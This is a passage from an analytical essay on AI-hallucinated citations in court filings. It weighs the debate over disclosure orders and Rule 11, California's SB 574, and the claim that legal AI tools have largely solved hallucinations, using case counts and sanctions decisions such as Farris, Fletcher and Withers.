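Grossman, Grimm and Brown (2023) argued against such orders in *Is Disclosure and Certification of the Use of Generative AI Really Necessary?* Grimm is a retired federal judge, and his co-authors work at the University of Waterloo. They thought the orders redundant because a lawyer who files unchecked cases from a chatbot has already failed to make the inquiry that Rule 11 requires and has probably broken Rules 1.1 and 3.3. They also doubted that one more order would deter someone who is not deterred by the threat of sanctions, public humiliation and loss of a licence.

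They also thought the orders did harm. Some were so broad or vague that a lawyer could not tell whether to disclose editing a brief with Grammarly or using an ordinary legal database with an AI search feature. Disclosure might reveal a lawyer's strategy, and lawyers afraid of breaking an unfamiliar order might avoid helpful tools. They preferred public notices reminding everyone to check citations. If a court felt it needed a rule, they preferred one rule for the whole court, adopted after public comment. They did not object to asking people without lawyers to disclose AI help.

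Gunder, a law professor at the University of Idaho, disagrees that Rule 11 is adequate. She accepts that it covers a failure to do research, but argues that courts will generally be unable to use it against lawyers who were merely negligent in relying on fake cases. This weakness, she argues, probably explains the new orders.

Her evidence comes largely from decisions that predate AI. Courts have never settled how much research is enough, and they hesitate to punish lawyers for doing it badly. A federal appeals court excused one filing as the product of "ineptitude and misguided legal research" rather than a failure to attempt any. Another held that merely incorrect legal statements do not violate the rule. Procedure adds further limits, including the bad-faith standard that Castel had to meet. Even in circuits without that standard, a judge who raises the matter unprompted cannot award legal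 fees unless the lawyer acted in bad faith. Critics Gunder cites say the 21-day window for withdrawing a filing encourages careless work, since a lawyer who gets caught can take the filing back.

The objections about procedure are strong, but the argument about negligence is weaker. Most of the lenient decisions concern lawyers who misread difficult law or missed part of it. Someone who cites a case without ever opening it has made no inquiry into that case. That is closer to another decision Gunder describes, in which a court punished a "flagrant failure to conduct any legal research". In *Nuvola*, Miller imposed a penalty on her own initiative even though she found carelessness and no bad faith. She applied a state rule, so her order does not bind federal courts, but the wording she relied on is almost the same as in the federal rule.

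Gunder and her opponents differ less about the remedy. She too finds many problems in the individual orders, and suggests that courts tell lawyers they may use generative AI as long as they meet their Rule 11 obligations. Like Grossman and colleagues, she favours local rules over a patchwork of orders.

In *Kjoller v. Superior Court*, a California case described by Jenner & Block, a prosecutor's brief cited eight cases. Three did not exist, and three more bore no resemblance to her account of them. She blamed "scrivener's errors". The Court of Appeal twice refused to impose sanctions, without giving reasons, before the state's Supreme Court unanimously ordered the lower court to require an explanation from the prosecution. Existing rules already prohibited false citations, but the defence had to go to the state's highest court before anyone acted on them.

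Two weeks later the state Senate passed SB 574, a bill on lawyers' and arbitrators' use of AI. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, according to *SB 574* (2026) on GovBuddy, a legislative tracker that publishes the final text. It should take effect on 1 January 2027, the usual date for new California laws. Lawyers who use generative AI will have to take reasonable steps to verify its output, including every citation to a case or statute, and correct any errors. They will also have to tell the court about any use of it in the documents they submit, a kind of requirement that Grossman, Grimm and Brown opposed, although a statewide law avoids the patchwork they complained about.

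A separate provision amends California's counterpart to Rule 11 to bar any court paper from containing a citation that a lawyer responsible for submitting it has not "personally verified", whether or not AI supplied the citation. The existing certification requires only a reasonable inquiry, so a lawyer could try to argue that trusting a respected research tool was reasonable, but the new provision rules out that argument. An earlier version would have required the lawyer to read each citation as well as verify it, but legislators removed the reading requirement shortly before the final vote, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *SB 574 Advances* (2026). The section does not define "verified", so courts may have to decide whether it is enough for a lawyer to look only at the passage displayed beside a Vincent memo.

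The new law also keeps a 21-day period in which a lawyer can avoid sanctions by withdrawing or correcting the paper, even when the judge raised the problem. The federal rule gives no such period when judges act on their own initiative. A lawyer who withdraws the paper could still face professional discipline, however, because withdrawal would not undo a breach of the separate duty to verify AI output.

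## Is the problem largely solved, as Riehl says?

Riehl thinks lawyers talk about hallucinations too much. He said so most bluntly in *Practical Uses for Legal AI*, the 11 March 2025 episode of John Grant's podcast The Agile Attorney. According to vLex's write-up, he told Grant that "we shouldn't talk about" ethics or hallucinations, because they give lawyers "an easy no button", a way to refuse AI without thinking about it. He said both are "largely solved problems" with tools like Vincent.

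Some of this only set the agenda for one conversation, since Grant wanted to skip the usual debates and discuss what small firms could do with AI. Riehl also limited his claim to tools that are secure, do not train on the lawyer's data, and bring hallucinations "pretty close to zero". His claim therefore covers Vincent and similar products, and a lawyer caught copying fabricated cases from ChatGPT does not refute it.

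Riehl has a point that lawyers can use fabricated citations as an excuse to reject AI. Much of what AI can do for a lawyer, such as summarising a client's emails, involves no citations, and *Mata* is a poor reason to avoid using it for that work. But this doesn't show that the problem is largely solved, because lawyers could use it as an excuse either way.

### Westlaw, the cloud and electronic discovery

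Grant said the argument reminded him of the debates over cloud computing 10 or 15 years earlier. Riehl agreed and added two more comparisons. When he was in law school in 1999, librarians told him not to trust Westlaw, because its copies of decisions contained errors that the printed books did not. He spent a lot of time "trudging to the stacks" and thinks it did not make him a better lawyer. Lawyers also used to insist that a human look at every document in electronic discovery, the search through emails and other digital files for material that the other side is entitled to see. Now, Riehl said, a lawyer who refuses to use software for that search is often violating an ethical duty.

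The cloud comparison answers a worry about confidentiality. Keeping a file on someone else's server may expose it, but the contents stay the same.

The librarians were worried about copying errors. A lawyer who read a decision on Westlaw was still reading the decision, even if a word or two had been miscopied. Westlaw is therefore a good comparison for the quoted passages that Vincent shows beside a memo, but a poor one for the memo itself, because a language model writes each memo from scratch.

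Electronic discovery is the closest comparison, because it also lets software make judgments lawyers used to make by reading. But a search through a million emails can miss some relevant ones and still be good enough, which is not true of a brief with one fake citation.

All three are also technologies that won. Lawyers have presumably resisted some products that deserved it, and nobody uses those as analogies.

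### What clients gain

The working group that Riehl chaired for the Minnesota bar made a stronger case for using AI, based on how it benefits clients. Competence includes knowing the benefits of relevant technology as well as the risks, so a lawyer can't assume that ignoring AI is safe. The group also noted that lawyers may not charge unreasonable fees, and that billing ten hours for a task a language model can do in two minutes may become unreasonable.

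Riehl gave Grant a similar example. As a new litigator, he often spent about eight hours reading hundreds of cases, finding the 20 that mattered and writing a memo. He said Vincent does all of this in a minute and a half. The lawyer can then charge less, or spend the same eight hours on the client's other questions.

These figures leave out the time spent checking. If a lawyer reads all 20 cases before citing them and takes 15 minutes over each, the job takes five hours. That is three hours less than before, and the client should benefit. But the work is less than twice as fast, rather than the more than 300 times implied by the minute and a half. A lawyer who bills for those five hours is not padding the bill.

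In court work, the fee argument and the claim that hallucinations are largely solved together discourage lawyers from verifying citations. The more a lawyer believes the claim, the more the five hours of reading seem like a waste, and a client who believes it may refuse to pay for them.

### The record since *Mata*

Charlotin's database is the best-known record of what has gone wrong. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, put its total at 2,334 cases worldwide on 23 November. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin says an entry is generally a decision in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. He leaves out fake citations that no court discussed, and some of the entries record only a warning.

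The count climbed steeply at first. On 12 October 2026, Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, reviewed the US entries involving lawyers and found four from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from 2026 up to that point. Most of these came after Riehl told Grant that the problem was largely solved. Ochsner reported in *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* that the pace had reached five or six cases a day by December 2025. Two months later the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, sanctioned a lawyer over a brief full of false quotations. Elrod (2026) wrote for the court in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* that the problem was "getting worse—not better".

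The problem may have started to ease since then. Robert reported 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Late additions will probably make the fall look smaller. The database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November, more than it listed for the fourth quarter, so some of the new entries must have been older decisions. Courts also take time to respond to a filing, so the numbers lag behind what lawyers are doing now. Still, lawyers are probably using AI more than they did a year ago, and a falling count despite that would be good news.

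Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools. "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered," he told Robert. This only partly supports Riehl, because if general-purpose chatbots have improved too, the problem may be shrinking for reasons that have little to do with lawyers switching to products like Vincent. Clio, by contrast, told lawyers in an unsigned post, *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, not to expect the next generation of models to fix the problem, and said hallucinations had become "more convincing, not rarer". That claim is hard to reconcile with Charlotin's figures, and is what one would expect from a company that sells an alternative to general-purpose chatbots.

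By Vaquill's count, 885 of the 1,492 US entries involved people representing themselves, which makes them a larger group than lawyers. Riehl's advice to buy a proper research tool is of little use to them, because Clio sells mainly to law firms and someone who cannot afford a lawyer is likely to turn to a free chatbot.

### One case in 42,000?

In the same post, Clio argued that hallucinations in court are "extraordinarily rare". It divided 955 US cases from Charlotin's database by the roughly 40 million US cases since January 2023 in Docket Alarm, a collection of court records. That is about one in 42,000 (Clio rounded it to 41,000), or 0.002%. The 40 million cases contain about 200 million filings, so the rate per filing is even lower.

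Clio cautioned that the 955 include only hallucinations that somebody caught, and that the 40 million include every case, whether or not anyone used AI. It acknowledged that the rate among lawyers who draft with chatbots could be much higher.

How much higher the rate is depends on numbers that nobody has. If people used AI to prepare filings in 5% of the cases, or two million, then 955 cases is about one in 2,100. If courts also noticed and wrote about only one in ten of the cases with false citations, the rate becomes one in 210. Neither assumption is an estimate, but both are plausible enough to show that one in 42,000 is a poor measure of the risk to a lawyer who uses AI. The denominator also includes many cases that end without anyone filing a brief that cites case law.

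The numerator is also out of date. When Clio revised the post, it raised the worldwide total from around 1,400 to around 1,600 but left the US figure at 955. With Vaquill's October figure of 1,492 and the same 40 million cases, the rate would be about one in 27,000.

These rates don't directly test Riehl's claim because they don't separate legal research tools from chatbots. Clio wrote that the lawyers who get caught "used general-purpose chatbots instead of tools built for legal work". AFP said more cautiously, in Digital Journal's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), that they were most often using chatbots. Vaquill found that 466 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers did not identify the tool. Of the 117 that named one, about 57 mentioned ChatGPT or a GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 mentioned a product sold to lawyers.

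ChatGPT is named most often, but legal products appear in roughly a quarter to a third of the entries that name a tool. This share is not an error rate either, because it doesn't show how many briefs lawyers write with each product. Lawyers explaining themselves to a judge may also be more willing to admit using Westlaw than ChatGPT.

### When the tool was made for lawyers

The Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026) comes close to the situation that Riehl considers safe. Steven Howe, a Kentucky lawyer with a 40-year career, was appealing a client's sentence at public expense. A staff member uploaded court documents to CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI product, to create a first draft, which Howe then worked on for six hours. The judges became suspicious partly because the brief's file name was "CoCounsel Skill Results".

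The authorities they questioned were all real, but three quotations attributed to them were false. The brief also said the same court had reversed a similar sentence increase in *United States v. Washington*, but the court had upheld it. In *United States v. Anthony*, the court had ruled for the defendant on an unrelated point, and the defendant had conceded the role that the brief said nobody had proved. Howe admitted that the software had produced the false quotations and that he had not checked the draft properly.

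The court thanked the lawyer for his candour, removed him from the case, denied him payment and sent its opinion to the disciplinary authorities. It wrote that lawyers must know how a tool can go wrong "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers".

The false quotations were invented, but the narrow definition of a hallucination covers only invented cases, so nothing in the opinion counts against CoCounsel under that definition. The passages that Vincent displays should be free of false quotations, though its memos may not be. It is also unclear from the opinion whether CoCounsel had the text of the two decisions as input when it generated the draft. It may have relied only on its training, even though the product could have looked them up.

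vLex has come up in court as well. In *Fletcher*, the lawyer, Heather Hersh, was asked to explain 16 false quotations and five other serious misstatements. She named vLex among several databases she said she had relied on. The court did not believe her account, made no finding that vLex had produced any of the errors, and fined her $2,500. The case is therefore no evidence against Vincent. It does suggest that false citations are changing, since Elrod observed that they now often take the form of false quotations or statements of law attributed to real cases.

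Jacquelene Robinson, a lawyer defending the insurer State Farm in Los Angeles, used Irys, a platform built for legal work. She mistakenly believed that it was connected to her firm's Westlaw subscription and that it checked citations, according to LAist's *State Farm defense lawyers admit AI generated fake cases in LA lawsuit* (2026). Her own review found seven nonexistent cases across eight filings. Lawyers for the homeowner suing State Farm told the court in August 2026 that they could not find the cases.

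Brinsa points out in *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* that Irys offers a case-law search and a separate citation check, but Irys's current documentation does not show which features Robinson had or used. A judge later ordered a State Farm attorney to pay $999.99, one cent less than the amount that would have required a notice to the State Bar, according to Law360's *State Farm Attorney Sanctioned $999.99 For AI Hallucinations*.

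Riehl could fairly answer that Robinson did not have the kind of tool he recommends, or did not use it as he advises, but she seems to have thought she did. His advice depends on a lawyer being able to tell whether an answer comes from real decisions, and a product can look like a legal database without working like one.

The same difficulty arose in Mississippi in *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a dispute over legal fees in which both sides cited hallucinated cases. Vaquill's *AI hallucination sanctions tracker* dates the order to 8 June 2026. Embry (2026) reported in *A Pox On Everyone's House* that the judge removed all four lawyers. According to Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Court*, another unsigned post, one of them had used a product made for in-house lawyers and trained on Texas law, knowing it was wrong for the job. A lawyer on the other side had used a tool called First Draft. She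 already knew about the hallucinations in the Mississippi case when she filed more in a separate bankruptcy case. The judge fined these two out-of-state lawyers and barred them from the district for two years. The judge also referred the two local lawyers for discipline because they had signed the filings, much as LoDuca did in *Mata*.

Clio presents *Withers* as a lesson in choosing the right tool. That is reasonable for the lawyer with the Texas product, but less so for a lawyer who kept filing hallucinations after a court had warned her.

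A firm can also build the wrong tool itself. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, a federal case in Wyoming, the injury firm Morgan & Morgan filed motions citing eight cases that its in-house AI platform had made up. A firm's own platform may be little more than a rebranded chatbot, and the eight invented cases suggest that this one was not writing from decisions it had retrieved. The judge sanctioned T. Michael Morgan in 2025 for allowing the filing. According to Calvert (2026), in *A Ceaseless Struggle*, a Massachusetts judge refused to let Morgan appear in another case in May 2026, partly because Morgan had not shown that he had learned from the first. Calvert also reported that Sullivan & Cromwell, one of New York's best-known firms, apologized to a bankruptcy judge in April for a filing with fabricated citations.

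Training and policies don't reliably prevent these errors either. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes *Leiske v. Kidd*, in which a lawyer filed a brief that cited real cases but included fake quotations from them. When he learned the quotations were fake, he filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but left the false account of the cases unchanged. He led his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm already had an AI policy and had trained over 200 staff. On 13 November 2026, the Delaware Court of Chancery ordered him, not the firm, to pay $2,500.
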